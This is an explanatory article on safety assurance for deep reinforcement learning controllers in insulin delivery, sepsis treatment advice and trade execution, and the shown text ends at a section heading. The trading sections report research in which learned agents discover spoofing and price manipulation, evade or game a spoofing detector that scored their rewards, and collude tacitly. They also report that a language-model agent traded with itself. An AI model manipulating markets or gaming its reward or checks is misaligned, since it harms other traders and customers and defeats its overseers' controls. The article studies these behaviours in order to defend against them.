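# Safety assurance of deep reinforcement learning controllers in healthcare and financial trading

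## What a learned controller does in a hospital and on a trading desk

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to make a sequence of decisions, such as how much insulin to give over a day or how many shares to buy in each second of an order. The trained network becomes a controller, which is software that repeatedly acts on a patient or a market and receives new measurements after every action. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence and argument, that such a controller is safe enough for a stated use. An engineer can often trace a conventional controller's decisions back to an equation or a rule, but a deep network's behaviour is determined by thousands or millions of numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. Assurance therefore has to draw on other kinds of evidence.

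### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the condition of the patient or market at one moment. The controller takes an *action*, such as giving a dose or placing an order, and the state changes. A *reward* function written by the designer assigns a number to each step. The *policy* is the learned rule, here a neural network, that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes. The policy and the patient or market form a *closed loop* because each affects what the other does next.

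The standard mathematical model of the controller's task is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) defines it by five items: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function, and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Raw measurements rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, a glucose reading of 120 mg/dL is reassuring if no insulin is active but worrying if the patient took five units half an hour ago. Designers therefore include recent doses and meals in the state, but it still omits some influences, such as a coming infection or another trader's hidden order.

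Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected *return*, the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and because it applies at every step, its effect depends on the time between decisions. With γ = 0.99 and a decision every five minutes, a reward one hour away keeps 89% of its weight and a reward four hours away keeps 62%. With the same γ and a decision every second, a reward at the end of a 30-minute order keeps about one hundred-millionth of its weight. The agent would then have almost no incentive to finish the order, so designers of trading agents set γ very close to 1, or drop the discount and fix an end time.

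### How a network learns a policy

*Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) divides the methods into those that learn a value function, search for a policy directly, or plan with a model of the environment. A value function estimates the return that follows an action in a given state. Suppose an insulin controller earns one point for each reading in the healthy range, and the network estimates that pausing insulin in some state is worth 40 points. The controller pauses insulin, earns 1 point, and arrives in a state whose best action has an estimated value of 42. The improved estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 42 = 42.58, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to move the network's output from 40 towards 42.58. It repeats this step millions of times. Policy search raises the probability of actions that led to better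 returns than usual, without estimating the value of each action. Actor–critic methods combine the two, with one network producing actions and another estimating their value.

Training requires a variety of actions, because a network learns nothing about an action that nobody tries. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this exploration can lead to harmful actions, and that reinforcement learning does not guarantee safety during learning or after deployment. No hospital or broker would let an untrained network experiment with doses or client money.

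One way round this is to train the network in a simulator, where it can make fatal mistakes thousands of times without harming anyone. The resulting policy suits the simulator, which may differ from the patient. The other way is *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the network learns from a fixed file of past decisions by doctors or traders. Offline learning goes wrong because the update above uses the estimated value of the *best* next action. If the records contain no example of an action in a given state, its estimated value is a guess, and the action can be chosen as best only because that guess is too high. In a simulator the controller would then try the action, earn a poor reward and correct the estimate, but it can't do this with a fixed file. Designers often penalise actions that stray from the recorded ones, which makes the policy safer but also ties it more closely to what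 people already do.

### Three running examples

| | Insulin controller | Sepsis adviser | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision interval | 5 minutes | 4 hours | 1 second |
| Typical run | 288 decisions a day | 18 decisions in three days | 1,800 decisions in a 30-minute order |
| Main observations | Glucose and its trend, recent insulin, announced meals | Blood pressure, laboratory results, earlier treatment | Prices, order book, time and shares remaining |
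| Action | Insulin for the next interval | Fluid and vasopressor dose | Size and price of the next order |
| Usual reward | Glucose in range | Survival | Low cost against a benchmark price |
| Who carries it out | The pump | A clinician | The trading system |

The insulin controller is for a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes little or no insulin. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and a pump delivers the dose. The interval matches that of Medtronic's commercial SmartGuard algorithm, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in August 2025. SmartGuard adjusts insulin every five minutes and leaves meal doses to the user (FDA, 2025).

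Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse and organs can fail. Clinicians give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. The adviser in this example picks one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, so it has 25 possible actions. It is an *advisory system*, so a clinician decides whether to follow its recommendation.

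*About Aiden*, from RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research group, describes the trading agent's task. A customer wants to buy or sell a certain number of units within a time window, and the broker seeks prices that lose as little as possible against a benchmark. If a share costs $50.00 when an order for 100,000 shares arrives and the agent pays $50.03 on average, it loses $3,000 against the arrival price. In a variant, the agent hedges by trading shares to offset the risk of another position, such as an option. Each hedging trade costs money, but skipping one leaves some risk in place.

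### Why test scores are not enough

A controller's actions affect the situations it faces next, whereas a program that reads X-rays can make a mistake without changing the next X-ray. If an insulin policy gives slightly larger doses than a patient's doctor would, it will cause more low glucose readings and must then act in conditions that the doctor's records seldom contain. As Marzari and colleagues put it, a policy "actively shapes the state distribution it encounters". Testers therefore cannot compare two policies by scoring them on the same recorded day, since each policy would have produced different data.

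The reward causes a different kind of problem because it measures only a proxy for safety. *Time in range*, for example, is the share of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL. A day with one hour at 190 and a day with one hour at 45 both score 96% if glucose is otherwise in range. The high hour is a minor problem, but the low one can cause confusion or unconsciousness. A designer can penalize low glucose more heavily, but must then decide how many hours at 190 are as bad as ten minutes at 45. In trading, an average reward can also hide rare, large losses. A policy that saves $1,000 on each of 99 orders and loses $90,000 on the hundredth saves an average of $90 an order, so it scores higher than a policy that saves $50 every time. Frommeyer and colleagues add that survival is only one of the outcomes that matter in medicine, along with tolerability, cost and quality of life, and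 that short-term and long-term rewards can conflict. They also warn of "reward hacking", in which an algorithm exploits a badly specified reward by physically nonsensical means.

Harm can also appear long after the action that caused it. Rapid-acting insulin begins to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peaks after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*), and sensor readings lag behind blood glucose. A controller can therefore deliver 12 to 24 more doses before the first one peaks, each reasonable given the latest reading but too much in total. In sepsis treatment, excess fluid may appear in the lungs days later, and if the reward is survival, a single outcome is the only feedback on 18 decisions. A trading agent can wait for better prices through most of an order and seem to keep costs low until the deadline forces it to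 buy the remainder at any price.

Small error rates matter more when a controller makes many decisions. Suppose each decision has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a seriously wrong action. The chance of at least one such action is 0.2% over the adviser's 18 decisions, 2.8% over a day of insulin control, and 90% over a trading day of six and a half hours with a decision every second. Real errors cluster, so these figures are only a guide to scale. Marzari and colleagues note that even a policy that is robust at every step can end in a safety violation, because small errors compound over a long horizon.

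### Patients can be modelled, markets answer back

Designers of medical controllers can draw on known physiology. Insulin lowers glucose by known routes and with roughly known delays, and the equations for these processes are incomplete but good enough to run commercial devices. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that model-based control can deteriorate when the model does not fit a person's insulin sensitivity, meals or activity, and that fat and protein delay the rise in glucose in ways that a carbohydrate count does not capture. Patients also change their habits when a device works well. The FDA (2026) summary for Insulet's Omnipod 6 describes an algorithm that adapts to how often the user requests doses and delivers more insulin automatically when needed. However, one patient's body does not adapt to the controller in another patient's pump.

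Market participants adjust to an agent's trades. If an agent buys at a steady pace, other traders can detect the pattern and raise their prices, and a strategy that worked last month may fail because its success led others to adapt. Historical data don't include these reactions. In a replay of a past order book, an agent can buy a million shares without moving the recorded price, because the people who set that price never saw its orders. A simulator with reactive traders helps only as far as the simulated reactions resemble real ones.

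Controllers can also react to each other. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, warned in April 2026 that AI can influence price formation without prior agreement. In the exploratory study behind the warning, *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), the AFM says it expects the way markets function to depend even more on how AI models are designed and how they interact. Even if a firm tests its own agent thoroughly, it has therefore tested only part of the system that will determine the outcome.

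### How far such controllers are in use

Commercial insulin systems use older control methods than deep reinforcement learning. Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues (2026), in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*, find three main classes of algorithm in the products now available. CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ use model predictive control (MPC), which forecasts glucose with equations and selects the dose with the best forecast. The MiniMed 780G uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which responds to the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate of change. The MD-Logic system uses fuzzy logic, which applies graded if-then rules that imitate a clinician's reasoning.

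Sources closer to the manufacturers agree where they name an algorithm. A January 2023 list by T1D Exchange, which the manufacturers reviewed, gives personalised MPC as the algorithm for Omnipod 5. *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, a crossover study, describes CamAPS FX as running an adaptive MPC algorithm that adjusts delivery every 8 to 12 minutes. Regulatory summaries tend to describe behaviour instead of naming the algorithm. According to the FDA (2026), Control-IQ+ begins to reduce insulin when it predicts that glucose will be at or below target in 30 minutes. Omnipod 6 doses every five minutes using a 60-minute prediction. Insulet declares that it has the same principles of operation as Omnipod 5, which suggests but does not confirm that it uses MPC.

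A learned controller has to outperform these products or match them at lower cost. Galeano and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials in which automated insulin delivery raised time in range by almost 11 percentage points over non-automated treatment. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues place reinforcement learning among the newest directions in the field, and it still needs safety validation and long-term clinical evidence. However, a small trial has already tested a neural-network controller on patients.

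Sepsis advisers are further from routine care. Frommeyer and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of reinforcement learning in personalised treatment from 2014 to 2024. They call sepsis management "a great candidate for RL research" and treat everyday use as a future step. Most of the evidence on both medical examples therefore comes from simulated patients and old hospital records.

In trading, at least one bank has used deep reinforcement learning to execute client orders. RBC Capital Markets launched its Aiden platform, which uses the technique, in October 2020 (RBC Capital Markets, 2020). Its first algorithm targets the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price over a period with larger trades counting for more. A second, Aiden Arrival, followed in 2022 and targets the price when the order arrives. The bank's announcement, carried by Finextra, mentions more than 300 data inputs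 and "guardrails". The trade publication Risk.net, in *RBC eyes AI to bolster FX and rates algos*, reports that Aiden is live for equities and that the bank plans to extend it to currencies and interest-rate products.

These accounts are good evidence that the systems are in use, but because they come largely from the seller, they are weak evidence of safety. They also leave unclear whether Aiden's network weights change as it trades. RBC Borealis writes that Aiden learns from its experiences in the market and adjusts in real time, which could describe changing weights or a fixed network responding to new inputs. If the weights change, a test run on Monday is weak evidence of how the network will behave on Friday.

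There is less evidence that reinforcement learning is used elsewhere in trading. The US securities regulator approved a Nasdaq order type in which an AI model uses more than 140 factors to adjust how long orders wait before they can trade (Nasdaq, 2023), but the model may not use reinforcement learning, and Nasdaq is an exchange, not a broker. In 2023 the AFM found that several Dutch firms widely used machine learning in their trading algorithms, mostly to predict prices, but it did not encounter reinforcement learning. AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a survey of 323 institutions, reports that firms trading on their own account use AI to predict prices and optimise strategies. Strategy optimisation is too broad a category to show how many run a learned policy. *AI in Trading* (2026), from the industry standards body FMSB, describes the use of more advanced AI in financial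 markets as "relatively nascent".

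## Turning hazards into requirements that can be checked

Safety engineers cannot test a controller against instructions such as "do not harm the patient" or "do not lose control of trading", because they don't specify what to measure or what counts as failure. Engineers start instead from *hazards*, which are states or behaviours of the system that can lead to harm, such as too much insulin or an uncontrolled stream of orders. For each hazard, they write a requirement that specifies what to measure, what value is unacceptable, in which conditions the limit applies, and how often the controller may break it.

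An engineer can turn the hazard of too much insulin into a limit that a computer can check at each of the day's 288 decisions. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, then 1.6 units of active insulin beyond the background dose that holds glucose steady would bring a reading of 150 mg/dL down to 70, the bottom of the healthy range. The engineer can therefore require that this extra active insulin never exceed (glucose − 70) / 50 units unless the user has announced a meal. At 120 mg/dL the limit is one unit, so a controller with five extra units still active fails the check.

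### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method for building a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The original method suits networks that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle, so the paper offers a template for medicine and trading but no evidence about either.

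| Stage | What it produces | In the vehicle example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Limits on failed missions, time in unsafe zones and collisions |
| 2. Safety requirements | The same requirements in a form that developers can implement | No change, because the network controls the whole vehicle |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; plans for training, internal testing and verification | A simulator that places the obstacle, goal and unsafe zones at random |
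| 4. Model learning | A trained policy, a development log and internal test results | A policy that passes the developers' 1,000 trials |
| 5. Model verification | Verification results and a log | Tests by a separate team, which the policy partly fails |
| 6. Model deployment | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour | Not reached |

Each stage adds to the argument in the safety case, and if a stage fails, the engineers return to an earlier one. The data stage differs most from the original method. A simulator generates the data while the policy learns, so engineers can't inspect a finished dataset and must instead show that the simulator is accurate and covers the conditions of use. The developers don't see the verification plan, so they can't tune the policy to pass it.

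The vehicle's engineers required it to reach its destination with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. In 500 random trials, it succeeded 60.8% of the time, spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones, and collided in 5.4% of missions. The verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps, so the policy failed two of the three requirements in a situation that random testing had mostly missed.

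The example also shows how a sound requirement can be checked incorrectly. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but both teams compared it with an average. If half the missions took one step and half took 30, the average would be 15.5, within the limit, even though half the missions broke it. The developers' success rate, 60.2% in 1,000 trials, has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the true rate could be 57%, below the required 60%. The verification team also translated the requirements into formulas for a model checker, a program that calculates probabilities in a simplified model of the system, but the formulas swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle. As printed, they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results make sense only if the labels are switched back, so this is probably a printing error, but the same mistake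 in the software could let a dangerous controller pass.

### Sudden dose changes in sepsis treatment

Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, pointed out a hazard in the AI Clinician, a sepsis adviser from Imperial College London. It ignores earlier states, so it could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against clinical practice. The body clears the common vasopressor norepinephrine within minutes, so a sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse. A sharp increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

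Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, measured this hazard in a similar adviser that uses a deep network. They began with the clinical workflow, in which a doctor proposes a dose, sees the network's recommendation and makes the final decision, and a nurse then gives the drug. Because the doctor proposes a dose first, researchers can measure how much the network changes doctors' decisions.

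Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers then searched the workflow for hazards. They used a list of guidewords (omission, commission, early, late, incorrect) to ask how each step could deviate from what its designers intended. For vasopressors they found six hazards:

- no drug given
- an unnecessary drug given
- the wrong drug given
- the wrong dose given
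- a sudden change between two consecutive doses
- a delay in giving the drug

The team traced hazards at the bedside back to their causes. They found 19 causes of a sudden dose change, including a kinked line, a nurse's calculation error, data from the wrong patient, and a doctor accepting a sharp change because the machine recommended it. Five causes were in the network's design and training: its input features, reward, cost function, settings and training data. The team wrote a requirement for each of these five, plus an overall requirement that sudden changes in recommended dose "shall be close to clinician practice".

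To test the overall requirement, the team defined a sudden change in dose as one of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is about the step between no drug and the highest of the five dose levels. Doctors had made at least one such change for 60 of the 2,160 test patients (3%). The original policy recommended sudden changes for 756 patients (35%). The team then added the change from the previous dose to the network's inputs and a penalty to the training objective. The penalty was proportional to max(|change| − 0.75, 0), which is zero for changes of 0.75 or less. The new policy recommended sudden changes for 170 patients (8%).

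Jia and colleagues consider the overall requirement met, but they don't define "close" numerically, and 8% is nearly three times the doctors' rate. If the team had set a limit of 4% of patients in advance, the new policy would have failed. The test also used patient records, so it can't show what doses the policy would recommend after several steps of its own treatment. Only this one hazard is worked through in the safety case, and the other five remain to be developed in the same way.

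### Four unsafe choices by doctors and the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied the original AMLAS method to the AI Clinician. Doctors don't agree on the best treatment for sepsis, and there is no good simulator for finding safe limits. The team therefore used the literature and several rounds of expert opinion to define four clearly dangerous choices, covering too little and too much of each treatment. They counted these choices in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records.

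| Unsafe choice | Patient's condition (pressures in mm Hg) | Decision points in this condition | Share where doctors made the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Highest vasopressor dose | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean arterial pressure at most 55, central venous pressure at most 5 | 661 | 53.8% |
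| Highest fluid dose | Mean arterial pressure at least 75, central venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid retained | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Central venous pressure, measured in a large vein near the heart, is a rough sign of how much fluid the circulation holds. Because no exact cut-off separates safe from unsafe blood pressure, the team repeated the comparison at a range of thresholds. The AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than doctors in three of the four scenarios, and the difference was not statistically significant for withholding fluid. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe choices (2.2%) and the AI Clinician made 20,079. The doctors' counts for the individual scenarios add up to 22,489, and the discrepancy could be due to overlap between scenarios or a misprint.

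The AI Clinician's original reward depended only on survival at 90 days. Festor and colleagues retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points, a figure they found by trial and error, for each recorded decision that matched one of the four scenarios. Unsafe choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total, and the new policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, against 0 for the doctors. Some of that fall comes from the penalties, which only the new score includes, so the fall doesn't measure a loss of benefit to patients.

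The retrained policy made only 6% fewer unsafe choices than the original. A penalty in the reward discourages an unsafe action but doesn't forbid it, so the policy will still choose the action if the expected gain outweighs the penalty. A requirement that the adviser never make these choices would have been violated 18,929 times.

Doctors' behaviour is also a doubtful benchmark. They left very low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases, which is too often to be mostly carelessness. They did this more often when patients were less ill, and some records probably come from patients at the end of life. Doctors also raise blood pressure on purpose after some brain haemorrhages. The doctors' 2.2% therefore includes some sound decisions, and a policy can score better than doctors partly by departing from those decisions.

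### Numerical limits for a trading agent

A trading firm can often derive an exposure limit from the largest loss it will accept. Suppose an agent hedges an option position on a $50 share, and the firm accepts a loss of up to $10,000 if the price suddenly moves by 2%. That move is $1 a share, so the agent's unhedged exposure must not exceed the equivalent of 10,000 shares.

A trading controller needs a limit on the age of the prices it uses. If a price typically moves by one cent in a second and successive moves are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of the delay and reaches five cents after 25 seconds. That is more than the three cents a share the whole order cost in the earlier example. Refusing to trade on a price more than one second old keeps the typical error to about a cent.

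The firm should limit the rate of orders to prevent runaway orders, and the number of shares to prevent excess position. An agent that decides once a second should not have to send more than 60 new orders a minute. A fault that repeats a 1,000-share order every second stays within that rate but could buy 1.8 million shares in half an hour. The firm should therefore require that shares bought plus shares in outstanding orders never exceed the customer's 100,000. If the check counted only completed purchases, the agent could send far too many orders before the first ones filled.

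*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested limits of this kind in a simulated market, although its agents were language models, not reinforcement learning policies. The limits bounded each agent's worst-case position and rejected any order larger than twice the usual quantity at the best price. They also capped the total quantity waiting on each side of the market at the same size, because a limit on single orders that rejects one order for 60 lots will accept six orders for 10. Another limit stopped new orders when an agent had cancelled more than 90% of at least 20 orders in the past 30 minutes.

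These limits also reduce legitimate trading. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as a market maker, offering both to buy and to sell, the full set cut its two-sided trading by about 15%. Most of the rejections came from a rule against having waiting orders at more than two prices on one side. A clean test result may also be weak evidence about the agent itself. Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions without limits and in none with them, but only because the software rejected every order that would have done so.

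### When profit rewards forbidden conduct

Limits on size and speed don't stop an agent from misleading other traders. In *spoofing*, a trader who wants to sell first places large buy orders, waits for others to raise their prices in response to the apparent demand, sells, and cancels the buy orders. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it executes. If the reward is profit alone, training favours this sequence whenever it earns more than honest trading.

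In *Learning Unfair Trading*, an early study, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave their agent separate "manipulative" actions and studied when using them would be profitable. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, showed that an agent can spoof by combining ordinary actions. His simulated market had 1,000 slower traders and 10 high-frequency traders that predicted prices from the order book. The agent used a simple form of Q-learning, without a deep network, to maximise profit. It could buy immediately, place buy orders just below the market price, cancel them, sell, or do nothing.

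Byrd also trained a detector on the actions of a hand-written spoofing program. The detector scores a sequence of 20 actions from 0 (honest) to 1 (spoofing). An agent that could not place waiting orders or cancel them made an average of $405 a day and scored zero. With the full set of actions, the agent made $61,764 and scored 0.755. Byrd then multiplied the reward for each profitable sale by one minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.8 counted as $200. Profit fell to $19,987 and the score fell to 0.072. When Byrd instead used the detector to make the agent less likely to choose suspicious actions, it made $21,871 and scored 0.043.

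The guided agents look much safer by these scores, but the same detector was used to train and score them. They still earned about 40 times as much as an honest hand-written strategy in the same market. The high-frequency traders lost an average of about $84,000 each a day when the guided agents traded, compared with about $1,800 when the restricted agent did. This may be because the guided agents found a form of manipulation that the detector doesn't recognise. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the detector recognises.

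In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested a deep network on a different scheme. Their simulated agent starts and ends with no shares and trades 21 times. A trade of size v permanently moves the price by an amount proportional to v^0.1, so a trade half as large still moves it 93% as far. Twenty small purchases therefore raise the price much more than one large purchase of the same total size, and the agent can then sell everything in one trade before that sale has its lasting effect on the price. After 500 training runs, the agent had learned to buy 20 times and then sell.

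The profit was statistically significant at low and medium volatility but not at high volatility, the level the researchers had estimated from Microsoft's share price. Part of the pattern came from the set-up, because the reward formula credited the agent for buying and the rules forced it to sell at the end. The experiment is stronger evidence that a deep network can exploit a flaw in a simulated market than that it would do so in a real one.

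In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas asked when spoofing becomes the best strategy for a market maker whose algorithm has no spoofing action. In their model, this depends on how strongly the designer penalises unsold inventory. A weak penalty makes spoofing more frequent, because the algorithm is penalised less if someone accepts its misleading order. They checked the conditions for spoofing against Nasdaq data from April 2023 and found that traders sent immediate purchases of Apple shares almost nine times as often when buy orders dominated the book as when sell orders did. A misleading order could exploit this reaction. For every stock they examined, some range of penalties made spoofing optimal. The result assumes that the market maker can shift the balance of buy and sell orders in the book, and it comes from a model fitted to data rather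 than from an algorithm trading on Nasdaq.

A test can't measure intent in a network's weights, so the requirement has to describe observable conduct. One of the rules that Nandi and colleagues use covers orders that are at least three times the usual quantity at the best price and within three price steps of that price. It flags such an order if the agent trades on the other side while the order is open, then cancels it within 180 seconds with less than 10% filled. They don't present the rule as a legal test, but a program can apply it to every order.

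### Trading algorithms that learn to cooperate

*Tacit collusion* means that competitors keep prices favourable to themselves without any agreement. Suppose two market makers each earn $10 a minute if both keep a wide gap between their buying and selling prices, and $5 if both keep a narrow one. If one narrows its gap first, it earns $15 for one minute, then its rival follows and each earns $5 a minute from then on. Keeping the gap wide is worth 10 / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and undercutting is worth 15 + 5γ / (1 − γ). Undercutting is worth more only if γ is below 0.5. Trading agents usually have a γ close to 1, so two agents that observe and react to each other's prices can each do best by keeping customers' costs high.

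Cartea and colleagues found a related kind of coordination in spoofing. When two market makers' algorithms learned while trading together, each learned to profit from the other's misleading orders, or one let the other profit. When the algorithms trained separately beforehand, they coordinated or interfered with each other, depending on their starting inventories. The study modeled coordinated spoofing and did not estimate how much customers would lose to collusion in a real market. Its results still mean that a firm should test its agent against copies of itself and other learning agents, and compare the resulting prices with a competitive benchmark.

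### Requirements for the insulin and trading examples

The numbers in this table are illustrations. A real team would set them from its own patients, markets and tolerance for loss.

| Example | Hazard | Measurable requirement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin | Too much active insulin | Extra active insulin never above (glucose − 70) / 50 units without an announced meal | Check of every simulated decision, and a proof where possible |
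| Insulin | Severe low glucose | Below 54 mg/dL on fewer than 1 in 1,000 days | 3,000 simulated days without an event for each type of patient, including exercise and missed meals |
| Insulin | Prolonged high glucose | Above 250 mg/dL for three hours on fewer than 1 in 100 days | 300 simulated days without an event, including blocked tubing |
| Trading | Runaway orders | At most 60 new orders a minute | Tests that inject repeated messages |
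| Trading | Excess position | Shares bought plus outstanding never above the customer's order | Tests with late reports of completed trades |
| Trading | Stale prices | No order on a price more than one second old | Tests with a frozen price feed |
| Trading | Unhedged exposure | Never above the equivalent of 10,000 shares | Simulated sudden price moves |
| Trading | Spoofing | No orders that match the cancellation rule above | Simulation with traders who react to orders |

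The figure of 3,000 days follows from the limit of 1 in 1,000. If low glucose occurred at that rate, the chance of 3,000 independent days without an event would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Observing no events in 3,000 days therefore supports the claim that the rate is below the limit with 95% confidence, but only for patients who behave like the simulated ones.

### Unlisted hazards and conflicting limits

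A controller can pass every test and still cause harm through a hazard that nobody listed. Imrie and colleagues note that their vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage some cargo without breaking any of the three requirements. Festor and colleagues left out several known hazards, such as giving a large volume of fluid quickly to a patient with heart failure. Other hazards don't show up in the data. Habli and colleagues explain that electronic records don't capture all fluid losses, so an adviser could recommend more fluid for a patient whom a doctor can see already has too much. They argue that nobody can write down the full intended function of such a system, because neither developers nor clinicians completely understand it. Engineers can use the log of erroneous behaviour in the last stage of AMLAS-RL to add hazards that appear only in use, although a patient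 or customer may already have been harmed by then.

Requirements can also conflict. The table needs the row on high glucose because an insulin controller that never delivered insulin would pass the other two, but the controller may face a reading of 260 while so much insulin is still active that another dose is unsafe. In sepsis, a patient whose blood pressure collapses may need the highest vasopressor dose at once, which a strict limit on sudden changes would forbid. When a price feed freezes, the stale-price limit stops the agent from hedging just as its exposure may be growing. The cancellation limit that Nandi and colleagues tested can have the same effect, because it blocks all new orders, including those that would reduce a position. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance which requirement to relax when two conflict. For example, they might exempt exposure-reducing orders from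 the cancellation limit, then test whether a faulty agent could use that exemption to keep trading.

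## Estimating from past records how a policy would behave

The direct way to find out whether a policy meets its requirements is to run it, but doctors can't give patients untested doses outside a formal trial, and a trial may need to be very large. If a policy cut deaths from 6.2% to 5.7%, a trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Researchers therefore often start with *off-policy evaluation*, which uses data produced by one policy to estimate how another would perform.

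Most published medical controllers have been evaluated only on past records. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning from 2016 to 2026. Of these, 45 relied on historical data alone, three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, and two tested them in a simulator.

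### Reweighting past patients

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to past patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Each patient's weight is a product over all the decisions in that patient's record:

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action in the recorded state, and b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that doctors take it. If patient i has weight wᵢ and return Gᵢ, the estimated value of the new policy is (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ for n patients.

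Suppose doctors saw 1,000 patients in the same state and gave a vasopressor to 250 of them, of whom 200 survived. The new policy would give the drug to everyone. Each treated patient gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4 and each untreated patient gets zero, so the estimated survival rate is 4 × 200 / 1,000 = 80%. The *effective sample size*, (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², is the number of equally weighted patients that would provide the same amount of information, which is 250 here.

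The effective sample size shrinks quickly as the number of decisions grows. Suppose a deterministic policy, which always picks the same action in a given state, agrees with clinicians at 25% of steps. If the steps are independent, the probability that a patient's record matches the policy for ten steps is 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million. A database of 17,000 patients would then contain about 0.02 matches on average, and any match would have a weight of about a million. At 60% agreement, the expected number of matches is about 103 over ten steps, but fewer than two over the sepsis adviser's 18 decisions.

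In real records, agreement with the policy at one step isn't independent of agreement at other steps. A patient who needs no vasopressor may receive treatment that matches the policy throughout, so more patients may match than this calculation suggests, but they may also be less ill than the rest. Researchers often use *weighted* importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. This prevents absurdly large estimates, but if only one patient matches, the estimate is that patient's outcome.

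Developers can keep the effective sample size high by making the policy imitate doctors, but then it has less room to improve on them. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that seeking higher estimated value moves the policy towards treatments that developers can't verify from the records.

### A policy that usually defers to doctors

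In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) dealt with this trade-off by letting doctors decide wherever the choice seemed to make little difference. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid through the urine, and the policy decides once a day whether to give one. The team trained it on hospital stays from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 stays from 2019. The policy groups patients into 60 states. It defers to doctors in 36, follows the majority of doctors in 22, and departs from the majority in two.

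In the test data, estimated mortality fell from 6.2% to 5.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a rise of 0.03 percentage points to a fall of 1.05, so it just included zero. The effective sample size was 3,168, which is unusually large for this kind of study. Without the deferral rule, no policy's effective sample size reached even 10% of the validation data.

Among the 2,152 stays that passed through the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The effective sample size was only 550, so the 2.2% corresponds to about 12 deaths, and a few unusual patients could change the result considerably. Earlier treatment also affects who reaches these states, so a doctor can't identify the same subgroup at admission.

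### Predicting outcomes instead of matching them

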